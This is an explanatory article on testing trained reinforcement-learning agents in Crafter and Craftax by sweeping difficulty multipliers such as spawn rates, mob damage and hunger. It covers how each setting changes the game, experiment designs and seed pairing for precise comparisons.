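# Testing trained game agents by scaling spawn rates, enemy health, damage and other difficulty settings

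## What a difficulty sweep measures

How hard a video game is depends partly on numbers in its code: how often monsters appear, how much health they have, how hard they hit, how fast the player gets hungry. A difficulty sweep changes one or more of these numbers in steps and records how well a game-playing program scores at each step. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers have often tested such programs in exactly the environment they trained in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this practice has produced programs that do badly on even slightly adjusted versions of the same task, a weakness that a sweep can reveal.

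### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each time step it receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, and picks an action. The game then advances one step and returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that it collects more reward. Once training stops, the researcher can freeze the weights so that π stays fixed during testing.

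An episode of play runs from a starting state to an ending, such as the player's death, after which the game restarts. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. Murphy (2024) defines return more generally in *Reinforcement Learning*, using a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86. Training algorithms commonly use such a discount, but the plain total is easier to read when scoring a finished agent, so "return" means the plain total from here on.

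### Play in Crafter and Craftax

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft and built for research. The player lives on a 64 by 64 grid of grassland, forest, lakes, mountains and caves, and must maintain levels of health, food, water and rest. Food, water and rest fall steadily. Drinking from a lake restores water, eating cows or home-grown fruit restores food, and sleeping restores rest, though sleep is only safe where monsters cannot reach. When any of these three levels hits zero, the player starts to lose health, and dies when health reaches zero. Zombies roam the grassland, in greater numbers at night, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves.

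In Crafter, the agent advances by making tools. It uses wood to make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mines stone with the pickaxe, and uses the stone to make better tools and a furnace, which it needs to get iron and finally diamonds. The game has 22 achievements, including collecting a diamond, defeating a zombie and waking up safely after sleep. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point recovered. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

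The health part of the reward has little direct effect on the return. The player starts with nine health points, the maximum, so recoveries offset losses and the total over an episode is between 0 and −0.9. A monster that hits twice as hard therefore lowers the return mainly by killing the player before it has unlocked more achievements.

In Hafner's tests, human experts averaged a return of 14.3 and random button-pressing averaged 2.1. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reached 4.2 on a deliberately tight budget of a million practice steps. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs on graphics processors, and trained PPO on it for a billion steps. PPO then averaged about 90% of the highest possible reward, after less than an hour on one processor. Training an agent to play this game well therefore now takes little computing. A sweep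 needs a skilled agent because an unskilled agent's score has little room to fall when the rules get harsher.

The same team built Craftax, a much larger game on the same base. It has magic, armour, potions, 19 kinds of creature, and nine floors joined by ladders. Creatures that the game controls are usually called "mobs", and Craftax has three types. Passive mobs, such as cows and snails, are food. Melee mobs, such as zombies, attack at close range, and ranged mobs, such as skeletons, shoot. There are 65 achievements, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points according to difficulty, for a maximum of 226.

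*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes each floor of Craftax as 48 by 48 squares, of which the player sees only the 9 by 11 area around itself, with no map of the rest. Standard methods are also far from solving the game. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) trained several agents for two billion steps each. Their best agent averaged a return of 48.55, and the strongest conventional agent averaged 41.59. The conventional agents reached the second underground floor in at most 9% of episodes. A sweep with agents like these mostly tests the top two floors, so doubling the health of a frost troll on the eighth floor would not affect their results.

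### One game as a family of games

A multiplier scales one quantity in the game, so 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. Mitsides and colleagues added nine multipliers to Craftax. Three scale the chance that passive, melee and ranged mobs appear, and two scale mob health and mob damage. The other four scale how fast the player gets hungry, thirsty and tired, how fast the player recovers health, how fast the player loses it, and how fast mana, the energy used for magic, recovers. They built the multipliers so that a language model could write practice levels of suitable difficulty (one of the starter levels cuts melee spawns to a twentieth of normal), but the multipliers can also be used for a sweep.

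Put the multipliers in a list, m = (m₁, m₂, …, m_k). Each choice of m gives a slightly different game, and all the choices together give a family of games with the original, m = (1, 1, …, 1), as one member. That member is the nominal setting. How well policy π does in game m is its average return there:

J(π, m) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Here r₁ to r_T are the rewards from the first step of an episode to the last, and E is the average over all randomness in the world the game generates, the events in it and the policy's choices. Nobody can compute J exactly for a game like Craftax, so the researcher estimates it by playing many episodes at the same m and averaging their returns. A sweep over melee spawns repeats this estimate at several multipliers, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, with everything else at 1.

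Such a family is called a contextual Markov decision process, which Kirk and colleagues define as a collection of environments indexed by a "context" that stays fixed within an episode and may differ between episodes. In general, the context can alter almost anything, including the reward. Difficulty multipliers alter only what happens after a given action in a given situation. They don't change the rewards, so a diamond is worth as much at doubled zombie spawns as at normal ones. Returns at different settings are therefore in the same unit, even though a point may be much harder to earn at one setting than at another.

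The agent usually cannot see m. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies the general case, in which the context is hidden and the agent has to infer it from its past interactions. In Craftax, for example, the non-pixel observation records which type of creature stands on each visible square, but not its remaining health. A zombie with doubled health therefore looks like any other zombie until it survives hits that would normally kill it. Higher damage shows up sooner, as a larger drop in the player's health, and a higher spawn rate shows up as more zombies on the screen.

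Noticing such a clue helps an agent only if it can remember it. A policy with memory could in principle conclude from the first fight that zombies have become tougher and avoid the second. A policy that reacts only to the current observation cannot do this, although it may still perform acceptably if it happens to be cautious. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao et al., 2018) makes the same distinction between robust policies, which perform acceptably across many variants, and adaptive ones, which identify the current variant and adjust to it. An agent that has played only at the nominal setting has had no reason to learn to adapt, because m never changed.

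### New worlds and new rules

Crafter and Craftax generate a new world for every episode, so a high average return shows that an agent can cope with different arrangements of lakes, caves and iron. It doesn't show that the agent can cope with different mechanics, because the number of blows a zombie survives and the time a full stomach lasts are the same in every world. Mitsides and colleagues point out that in Craftax the random seed, the number from which the game generates its world, determines the terrain layout but not the mechanics.

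In Craftax, an ordinary zombie blow removes two health points, so without recovery a player with nine points and no armour dies at the fifth blow. This is true in every world the game can generate, so an agent can safely learn habits that depend on it, such as finishing a fight at five health points instead of running away. With the damage multiplier set to 2, the third blow kills and the same habit becomes dangerous. Practice on new maps at the normal damage setting would not have revealed this.

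Kirk and colleagues list Crafter among the environments that vary only in their starting state, which is set by the seed. They judge that a test shows little about generalisation, beyond the fact that the agent has not memorised its levels, when the agent trains on the full range of seeds and the tester holds back only a few. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 varied the starting state and 19 varied the rules. They advise designers to combine random generation with factors that the researcher can set directly, as adding multipliers to Craftax does.

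Multipliers change the rules only mildly. Under a multiplier of 2 or 0.5, Crafter's zombies still hurt and its cows still feed the player, and only the amounts change. *Mars* (2024) alters Crafter more drastically, with options such as zombies that shoot arrows and lava that restores health when the player drinks it, so an agent's knowledge of what things do can be wrong. An agent that holds up well in a difficulty sweep has shown that it tolerates changed amounts, but it might still fail when objects have different effects, as in *Mars*.

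### Training on many settings

Domain randomisation means training a model in an environment whose settings are drawn at random, usually afresh for each episode. The term became known through robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and found that it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, reality may look like one more variation. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomised the simulator's physics instead of its images and transferred a policy for pushing objects to a real robot arm. Their work is the closer precedent for randomising a game's multipliers.

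*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes the present-day form of domain randomization, in which the trainer draws a set of parameters at the start of each episode that determine how the environment responds to actions. For a game, the parameters are m.

Matthews and colleagues and Mitsides and colleagues both report Craftax results for a method they call domain randomisation, which in both cases means training on randomly generated worlds under the ordinary rules. Those results are not evidence of how agents trained on random multipliers behave.

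### Three experiments with doubled zombies

Suppose a researcher reports an agent's score in Craftax with the melee spawn multiplier at 2, so that zombies are twice as likely to appear. The score could come from any of three experiments, and its meaning depends on which one. The returns below are invented to show the difference.

| Experiment | Agent that plays | Return at normal spawns | Return at doubled spawns |
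|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sweep | One agent, trained at normal spawns | 40 | 25 |
| Retrained sweep | A separate agent for each column, trained at that column's setting | 40 | 34 |
| Randomised training, then a test | One agent, trained on multipliers drawn between 0.5 and 3 | 38 | 32 |

In a zero-shot sweep, the researcher changes the multiplier and runs a finished agent without training it at the new setting, though an agent with memory may still adjust its play within an episode. The experiment measures how well skill learned with the ordinary number of zombies carries over to a world with more of them. In the example it carries over badly, and the agent loses 15 points. The loss alone doesn't show how much of the drop any agent would have suffered, because a world with more zombies may offer fewer points.

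A retrained sweep trains a new agent from scratch at each value, so every point on its curve belongs to a different agent. It measures how much a given training method can achieve when the agent has practised at that setting. The 34 in the table shows that at least 34 points are achievable with doubled zombies. The sweep doesn't measure whether the original agent is robust, because the curve could be flat even if each agent collapsed at every setting but its own. Subtracting the zero-shot result of 25 from the retrained 34 gives a specialist gap of nine points, which is the basis for telling a brittle agent from a harder game. The drawback is that five multiplier values need five training runs, while a zero-shot sweep needs one.

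An agent trained on randomised settings still needs a test afterwards. The test measures whether a single policy can cope with a range of spawn rates, and how much it loses at the original setting in exchange (two points in the example). It can use the same procedure as a zero-shot sweep, with frozen weights and a series of multipliers, but the settings are more familiar to the agent. This agent met spawn rates around 2 many times in training, so its 32 points are no evidence that it could handle a rate of 5.

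Packer and colleagues built this distinction into their benchmark of simple control and locomotion tasks. Each task had a default version with fixed parameters, a random version with parameters drawn at random from an interval around the defaults, and an extreme version with parameters drawn at random from more extreme intervals on either side. Different pairings of training and test versions separate the cases. Training on the default version and testing on the random one corresponds to a zero-shot sweep, while training on the random version and testing on the extreme one shows whether randomised training helps beyond the range it covered. For zombies, the three versions might use a multiplier fixed at 1, multipliers between 0.5 and 3, and multipliers below 0.5 or above 3.

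## Choosing the multipliers and checking what each one changes

To interpret a range of multipliers such as 0.5 to 3, the tester has to trace each number through the code to the event it changes. Doubling the spawn chance can double the number of zombies in one place but add hardly any in another, and raising monster damage from 1.5 to 2 can leave a fight exactly as deadly as before.

### The available settings

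MiniCraftax, the adjustable version of Craftax by Mitsides and colleagues, has three settings that are plain numbers in addition to the nine multipliers. The code enforces a minimum for each of the 12 settings but no maximum.

| Setting | Original value | Minimum | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive spawns | 1 | 0 | Food animals appear more often |
| Melee spawns | 1 | 0 | Zombies and other close-range mobs appear more often |
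| Ranged spawns | 1 | 0 | Skeletons and other shooters appear more often |
| Mob health | 1 | 0.01 | Every new mob has more health, cows included |
| Mob damage | 1 | 0 | Blows and projectiles hurt more |
| Chase distance | 10 squares | 1 | Melee mobs start chasing from further away |
| Kills to open a ladder | 8 | 0 | The way down stays shut for longer |
| Needs depletion | 1 | 0 | The player gets hungry, thirsty and tired faster |
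| Health recovery | 1 | 0.01 | The player heals faster |
| Health loss | 1 | 0 | Starvation, thirst and exhaustion do more harm |
| Mana recovery | 1 | 0.01 | Intelligence speeds up mana recovery more |
| Plant ripening time | 600 steps | 2 | Saplings take longer to become food |

Raising some settings, such as the number of cows or the speed of healing, makes the game easier, so a sweep towards greater difficulty has to lower them. The minimums matter too, because a tester who sets the health recovery multiplier to 0 gets 0.01 instead.

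Standard Craftax lets testers change almost none of these settings. Its parameters include the length of a day (300 steps), the distance at which mobs vanish (14 squares), the number of mobs a floor can hold and the size of the map. EnvPool, a library that reimplements Craftax and Craftax-Classic in C++, lets users set day length, vanishing distance and mob limits in both games. Its documentation lists mob health and spawn chances as settings for Craftax-Classic only. A tester who wants to change damage or hunger in full Craftax must therefore use MiniCraftax or edit the game.

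The standard parameters can still change the difficulty, sometimes abruptly. Outside the final boss fight, melee mobs such as zombies can only appear more than 9 squares from the player and within the vanishing distance. Cutting the vanishing distance from 14 to 9 leaves no square where they could appear.

### Spawn chances and the limit on mobs

Mitsides and colleagues describe in plain language how the game advances by one step. At each step, the game may add a melee mob to the player's floor. On the surface, the base chance is 0.02 in full daylight and rises by up to 0.1 at night, with the increase proportional to the square of the darkness. Underground, it is always 0.06. The multiplier scales this chance, and the game then triples it on any floor where the player hasn't yet made enough kills to open the ladder down. The tripling doesn't apply on the surface because the game credits the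 player with ten kills there at the start.

| Where the player is | Melee spawn chance per step at multiplier 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 | At 4 | Multiplier at which the chance reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, full daylight | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 50 |
| Surface, complete darkness | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 8.3 |
| First underground floor, ladder shut | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 5.6 |
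| First underground floor, ladder open | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 16.7 |

The effect levels off long before these chances reach 1, because a floor can hold only three melee mobs, three passive mobs and two ranged mobs. On the surface by day, an empty floor takes about 150 steps to fill up with three zombies at the original setting and about 75 at a multiplier of 2, if there is room for them and none die or wander off, so the player meets noticeably more zombies. On the first underground floor, with the ladder still shut, three melee mobs arrive in about 17 steps at the original setting. Doubling the chance cuts this to about 8 steps, but the floor is full most of the time either way. The main difference there is that a replacement arrives about 3 steps after a kill instead of 6.

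In a sweep from 1 to 8, the score may therefore fall at first and then level off because the number of monsters has stopped rising. To add more monsters, the tester has to raise the limit on melee mobs, which standard Craftax does expose as a parameter.

Passive mobs reach their limit even sooner. Their base spawn chance is 0.1 per step on most floors, so an empty surface reaches its limit of three cows in about 30 steps, and doubling the multiplier adds little food. Reducing the multiplier has a larger effect, since a multiplier of 0.1 produces one cow every 100 steps on average.

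### From a spawn to a fight

A new zombie still has to reach the player. It always starts out of sight, because no visible square is more than 9 squares away. Each step, a melee mob inside the chase distance has a 75% chance of moving straight towards the player. Otherwise it moves in a random direction. Once next to the player, it attacks and then has a five-step cooldown.

At the original setting, melee mobs chase the player from less than 10 squares away, counted along rows and columns. They spawn more than 9 squares away, so every new one starts just outside chasing range and wanders. At a chase distance of 15, many would head for the player as soon as they spawned, while at 5, many would probably wander off and disappear without a fight. Changing the chase distance could therefore affect the number of fights as much as the spawn multiplier does, even though it adds no mobs. Values far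 above 14 can add little, because mobs that far away disappear.

Ranged mobs back away when the player is within 3 squares, approach from 6 or more, and shoot from 4 or 5 squares away or when cornered. Their projectiles destroy any crafting table or furnace they hit. With more skeletons, the player can therefore lose wood and stone as well as health, and a lower score at a high ranged multiplier may come partly from interrupted toolmaking.

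### Damage works in steps

The damage multiplier applies to blows and projectiles alike. With 9 health points and an ordinary zombie blow of 2, the number of blows needed to kill the player at damage multiplier m is

blows = ⌈9 / (2m)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The formula leaves out healing, armour and sleep, and it holds only for a player at starting strength, because, as Matthews and colleagues explain, strength adds health. The same calculation works for the stronger melee mobs on the two floors below, orc soldiers with 3 points per blow and gnome warriors with 4.

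| Damage multiplier | Zombie blows to kill | Orc soldier blows to kill | Gnome warrior blows to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A player at full health dies after the same number of blows at 1.5 and 2, so nothing in the table changes between them. A tester who used only those two values could find equal scores for this reason and mistake them for evidence that the agent copes well with rising damage. The two values do differ for a wounded player, which with 4 health points left survives one zombie blow at 1.5 but not at 2. Going from 2 to 2.25 is a smaller increase, but it reduces the number of zombie blows that kill a player at full health from three to two.

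For zombies, the steps fall at 1.125, 1.5, 2.25 and 4.5. Above 4.5 one blow kills, so a further increase makes no difference to a fight with a zombie. It is best not to test exactly on a step. At 2.25, two blows remove exactly nine points, so a player who recovers one point of health between them survives. A value of 2.5 avoids this because two blows remove ten points.

A melee blow does 2.5 times its usual damage to a sleeping player and wakes it up. At the original setting, a zombie's blow takes 5 of a healthy sleeping player's 9 health points, but at a damage multiplier of 1.8 or more it takes all 9. An agent that sleeps in the open might therefore survive the blow at 1.5 and die at 2, although a zombie needs three blows to kill it when it is awake at both settings.

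### Monster health depends on the sword

The health multiplier takes effect when a mob spawns. An ordinary zombie has 5 health points and no defence, so at health multiplier h, a player who deals d damage per blow needs ⌈5h / d⌉ blows to kill it. The value of d depends on the sword, and the tester should read it from the combat code before planning a sweep. The values of d below are assumed for illustration.

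| Assumed damage per blow | Blows to kill a zombie at health multiplier 1 | At 1.1 | At 1.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With these numbers, 10% more health doubles the blows needed by an agent with the strongest sword and changes nothing for an agent with either of the middle two. An agent usually improves its sword during an episode, so the same multiplier can lengthen fights early on and have no effect later, or the reverse. Extra blows reduce the agent's health mainly when they prolong the fight past the zombie's five-step cooldown, which gives the zombie another attack.

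The health multiplier applies to every mob, including cows, which have 3 health points. If a bare-handed blow removes 1 point, doubling health means the agent needs six blows instead of three to get a meal. A tester who wants only tougher monsters has to change the code so that passive mobs keep their original health.

The health multiplier doesn't affect mobs that the tester places in the world before the episode starts, because the placement function gives them their original health. Craftax normally starts with no mobs, so an ordinary sweep isn't affected. But if a tester placed a zombie near the player to guarantee a fight and set the multiplier to 2, the zombie would still have its original health, and the agent's unchanged success rate would look like robustness.

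Even the original values need checking. The mob table that Mitsides and colleagues give their language model lists 7 health points for an orc soldier and 9 for a gnome warrior. These values are swapped in the game constants printed in the same appendix, which the code looks up by mob type. Anyone calculating the steps for orc soldiers from the table would put them in the wrong places.

### Hunger, healing and mana run on counters

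Hunger works through a hidden counter that rises a little at each step. When it passes 25, the player loses one food point. Thirst and fatigue have thresholds of 20 and 30. The needs multiplier scales how fast all three counters rise. If a counter rises by 1 per step at the original setting and restarts from zero after passing its threshold T, the player loses a point every

⌊T / m⌋ + 1 steps

where the brackets now mean rounding down. For food this gives 26 steps at a multiplier of 1, 13 at 2 and 7 at 4. The response is still stepwise, but the steps are fine enough that a tester can treat it as nearly smooth over this range. A full stomach of nine points lasts 234 steps at the original setting and 117 at double speed.

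Doubling the needs multiplier reduces survival time by less than half, because water runs out sooner but health then drains at the same speed. At a multiplier of 1, a player who stands still and never drinks runs out of water after 189 steps, then loses one health point every 16 steps and dies after about 333 steps. At a multiplier of 2, water runs out after 99 steps and the player dies after about 243. A separate multiplier, health loss, controls how fast health drains.

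Despite its name, that multiplier acts only while food, water or energy is at zero and has nothing to do with monsters. An agent that always eats and drinks in time will score the same at a health loss of 1 and 10, so the flat curve shows only that it never starved.

Health recovery uses a counter that rises only when the player has some food, water and energy. The player regains a point when the counter passes 25, which takes 26 steps awake and 13 asleep. Recovering from one zombie blow while awake therefore takes about 52 steps. One of the starter levels that Mitsides and colleagues wrote sets the multiplier to 5 to make a zombie fight easier. By the formula, an awake player then regains a point every 6 steps. This is a little over four times as fast, rather than five, because five steps only bring the counter to 25.

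The mana multiplier does least of all. The documentation describes it as scaling the speed of mana recovery, but in the game's formula it scales only the bonus from intelligence:

recovery rate = base rate × (1 + 0.25 × (intelligence − 1) × m)

The player starts with an intelligence of 1, which makes the bonus zero whatever m is. Raising intelligence takes an experience point, which the player earns only on reaching a new floor, so a sweep over m would compare identical games for an agent that stays on the surface. At an intelligence of 2, doubling m raises the recovery rate from 1.25 to 1.5 times the base, a gain of 20%.

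### Three changes in one setting

Crafter offers a useful contrast, because one number there can control several things. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, tested language-model agents in Crafter with no zombies, the ordinary number and what they call a doubled spawn frequency. They controlled this with a single setting, f, which has three effects in each part of the map where zombies can live:

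- The chance that a zombie appears is min(1, 0.3f) per step.
- The chance that a zombie disappears is min(1, 0.4f) per step.
- The number of zombies the game aims for is f times the usual number.

| f | Chance of appearing | Chance of disappearing | Target number of zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Usual |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 × usual |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 3 × usual |
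| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 × usual |

At f = 2, the game doubles its target number of zombies and replaces zombies faster. A zombie chasing the player may vanish sooner, which could make each encounter less dangerous even as encounters become more common. The formula alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

The effect of doubling f also depends on its starting value. Raising f from 1 to 2 doubles the target and the chances of appearing and disappearing. The chance of disappearing stops rising at f = 2.5 and the chance of appearing at about 3.33, so raising f from 4 to 8 doubles only the target. Huang and colleagues used only values below these limits. In MiniCraftax, the melee multiplier changes only the chance of appearing, so "doubled zombies" describes a different experiment in each game.

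### When an easier setting lowers the possible score

Fewer monsters usually make survival easier, but the player also needs monsters to make progress. On the first underground floor of Craftax, the ladder down opens after the player kills eight melee or ranged mobs. While it is shut, the two types have a combined spawn chance of 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.33 per step, so eight appear in about 24 steps if the player kills them as fast as they come. With both spawn multipliers at 0.1, eight take about 242 steps, slightly longer than a full stomach lasts. Each fight is as hard as before and the player has more time to recover between fights, but it has to find food and water while it waits.

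When the multiplier is zero, the player can still enter the first underground floor, but the ladder to the floors below never opens. The rewards for defeating monsters, entering the deeper floors, eating a bat and enchanting equipment become impossible to earn. Together they account for at least 147 of the 226 points, which leaves at most 79. An agent that rarely gets past the first underground floor would lose far less, but it would still lose the eight points for defeating zombies, skeletons and the two kinds of orc.

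Crafter has no ladders, so its loss is smaller. Removing all zombies makes it impossible to earn one of the 22 achievements, defeating a zombie, so the best possible result falls to 21 achievements, or 95.5% of the total. If an agent normally defeats a zombie in 80% of its episodes, its average return falls by 0.8 points without zombies, unless the safer world lets it earn those points elsewhere.

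Other settings have similar traps:

- **Needs depletion at 0.** The player can fall asleep only when its energy is below the maximum. If it never gets tired, it can't earn the achievement for waking up, short of drinking a potion that drains energy.
- **Passive spawns at 0.** The player can't eat a cow, a snail or a bat, which together are worth seven points, and has only plants for food.
- **Plant ripening time.** An agent whose episodes last 500 steps can never eat a plant that takes 600 steps to ripen. Raising the time to 1,200 costs this agent nothing, while lowering it to 200 makes another achievement possible.
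- **Kills to open a ladder above 10.** The surface starts with a credit of ten kills, so its ladder is open at any requirement up to 10. At 12 it is shut until the player makes two more kills, and spawn chances on the surface triple in the meantime. A sweep over 4, 8 and 12 therefore changes the surface only at its last value.

A tester can avoid some of these problems by using a small value instead of zero. A melee multiplier of 0.05 keeps every achievement possible in principle, although the agent may run out of time or food before it meets enough monsters. If the tester specifically wants to study zero, they should list the achievements that remain possible and compare agents on those.

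### Logging the game before testing an agent

The calculations above are predictions about the code, and a short trial can check them. It needs no trained agent. A trained agent would even get in the way, because it may flee when monsters hit harder, and the log would then mix the change in the game with the change in its behaviour. A few scripted players that follow the same rule at every value work better:

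1. **Check the original game.** With every setting at its original value, the modified game should produce the same rates of spawning, damage and hunger as standard Craftax. If it doesn't, the modification has changed something besides the settings.
2. **Write a script for each mechanism.** One player stands still, so that zombies come to it. A second walks up to the nearest mob and attacks it until one of them dies. A third stands still in a world without hostile mobs and never eats or drinks.
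3. **Log events at every planned value.** The log should record each new mob with its type, floor and health, the number of mobs present at each step, the size of every loss of health, the number of blows in each fight and the cause of each death. It should also record when each ladder opens.
4. **Compare the log with the predictions.** Each setting needs at least one event that it should change directly, as in the table below.

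| Setting | Event to log | Expected at multiplier 1 | Expected at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee spawns | Average steps until a new zombie, surface by day, below the limit | 50 | 25 |
| Mob damage | Health lost to one zombie blow, awake and without armour | 2 | 4 |
| Mob health | Health of a newly appeared zombie | 5 | 10 |
| Needs depletion | Steps per food point lost, awake | 26 | 13 |
| Health recovery | Steps per health point regained, awake | 26 | 13 |
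| Health loss | Steps per health point lost without water, awake | 16 | 8 |
| Mana recovery | Steps per mana point at intelligence 1 | Any fixed number | The same number |

A mismatch can be harmless. For example, new zombies may arrive more slowly than every 50 steps because lakes and trees occupy many of the squares where they could appear. But if the average interval doesn't fall when the multiplier doubles, either the setting isn't reaching the game or the floor is already full. You can tell which from the count of mobs present at each step.

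The tester can then use the log to choose which values to test. If zombie damage is the only concern, 1.5 and 2 are close to duplicates, and the tester could replace one of them with 2.5. If the average number of zombies stops growing at a multiplier of 4, there is no reason to run episodes at 8. The measured quantities also belong in the published results beside the multipliers, because "an average of 1.4 zombies nearby instead of 0.8" (invented figures) describes the harder game better than "melee spawns × 2".

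## Running the sweep: values, worlds, seeds and error bars

After confirming from the log what a multiplier changes, the tester can run a zero-shot sweep of that multiplier by freezing a trained agent, testing it on the same set of worlds at each value and comparing the scores. It is harder to decide how many worlds and agents the comparison needs.

### Freezing the agent

Switching off the learning algorithm doesn't always stop the agent from changing during the sweep. Many training programs rescale observations by a running average and keep updating that average during play, so the tester has to stop those updates too. An agent with memory should start every episode with its memory empty.

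If the agent sampled its actions from its policy's probabilities during training, it should do the same in the test. Always taking the most probable action would remove some noise, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against the equivalent practice with language models because it changes the behaviour being tested.

The tester should also choose the checkpoint (the saved version of the agent), usually the last one, before seeing any results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) compared learning algorithms on 26 Atari games. They found that scoring each algorithm by its best result during training, instead of its final one, changed scores by more than the real differences between algorithms.

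The last checkpoint can still perform unusually well by chance. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports that the return of a typical agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over its last 20 checkpoints, depending on the task and the version of DQN. Running two or three late checkpoints at multiplier 1 to check whether an agent has this problem takes little compute.

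### Values, episode limit and score

A multiplier changes a quantity by a ratio, so its values should be evenly spaced on a log scale, for example 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Each value is twice the one before, and the list includes settings both easier and harder than the original game. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 would include no easier setting, and the first step would double the quantity while the last would increase it by only a third.

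The tester then adds values near known thresholds. For zombie damage, adding 1.25 and 5 lets the sweep cover every number of blows needed to kill a healthy player, from five down to one. Zero cannot be placed on a log scale, so it is best to treat it as a separate condition.

The episode limit matters most at the easy end of the sweep, where agents live longest. Huang and colleagues stopped their Crafter episodes at 2,000 steps instead of the usual 10,000. Suppose an agent survives 1,500 steps at normal damage and would survive 4,000 at half damage. With a 2,000-step limit, it gains only 500 steps, and the curve flattens for a reason unrelated to skill. The limit is an ordinary setting in EnvPool, and published results should include it.

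Crafter has at least three scoring rules in use, and they can give different results for the same episodes. The return adds up rewards, Huang and colleagues count the share of the 22 achievements unlocked, and the game's official score is a geometric mean of the success rates. The geometric mean is very sensitive to rare achievements. If an achievement's success rate falls from 2% to zero, the official score drops roughly 50 times as much as if it falls from 90% to 88%, while the average return drops by the same amount in both cases. The tester should pick one rule as the main measure before the sweep starts.

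### The same worlds at every value

Some worlds are easier than others because water and iron are close to the start. If the agent plays one set of worlds at multiplier 1 and another at multiplier 2, part of the difference in score will come from luck with the terrain. Using the same list of world seeds at every multiplier removes most of that luck. The list should contain only seeds that the agent didn't see in training.

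Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the formula behind this for paired simulations. Let Y₁ be the return in a world at multiplier 1 and Y₂ the return in the same world at multiplier 2. Over n worlds, the average difference D has variance

Var(D) = [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₂)] / n

The covariance is positive when worlds with high returns at one setting tend to have high returns at the other. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 12 at both settings and a correlation of 0.5 across worlds. The difference within a world then has a standard deviation of 12, compared with 17 for two unrelated worlds, so the tester needs half as many episodes for the same precision. When the spreads are equal, the proportion of episodes saved equals the correlation, so the tester saves a fifth of the episodes at a correlation of 0.2.

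The correlation is often lower than hoped. Buffalo and colleagues describe the cause in simulated epidemics, and it applies to games too. An ordinary random number generator works like a long list that the program reads in order. If everything in the game reads from one list, an extra zombie uses extra numbers, and every later event gets a different number. Two episodes with the same seed then share little beyond their starting map.

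Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, so that the same event gets the same number however many others came before it. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that a similar alignment greatly reduced the number of simulations needed in some applications. Craftax makes part of this easy because it uses JAX, a programming library in which the program passes random keys explicitly. A tester can therefore derive each step's key from the world seed and the step number.

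The episodes will still diverge, because the same random number can have different consequences. In a spawn sweep, suppose the random draw at some step in full daylight is 0.03. At multiplier 1 the spawn chance is 0.02 and nothing happens, but at multiplier 2 it is 0.04, so a zombie appears, the agent runs away, and a hundred steps later it may be at a different lake. This divergence is part of the effect under study, so it should stay. In a damage sweep with aligned random numbers, the two episodes stay identical until the first blow or arrow lands, so pairing may help more there.

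None of this biases the average at any setting. Pairing affects only the precision of the comparison, and Buffalo and colleagues warn that when the random numbers are misaligned, its effect is unpredictable and can even reduce precision. Miller recommends publishing the correlation along with the difference so that readers can see how much pairing helped.

Automatic restarts can silently undo the pairing. If the program starts a new world as soon as the agent dies, that world may depend on the step at which the first episode ended, which changes with the multiplier. Stopping after a fixed number of steps and counting only finished episodes over-represents episodes in which the agent died early. Playing exactly one episode per listed seed, to its end, avoids both problems.

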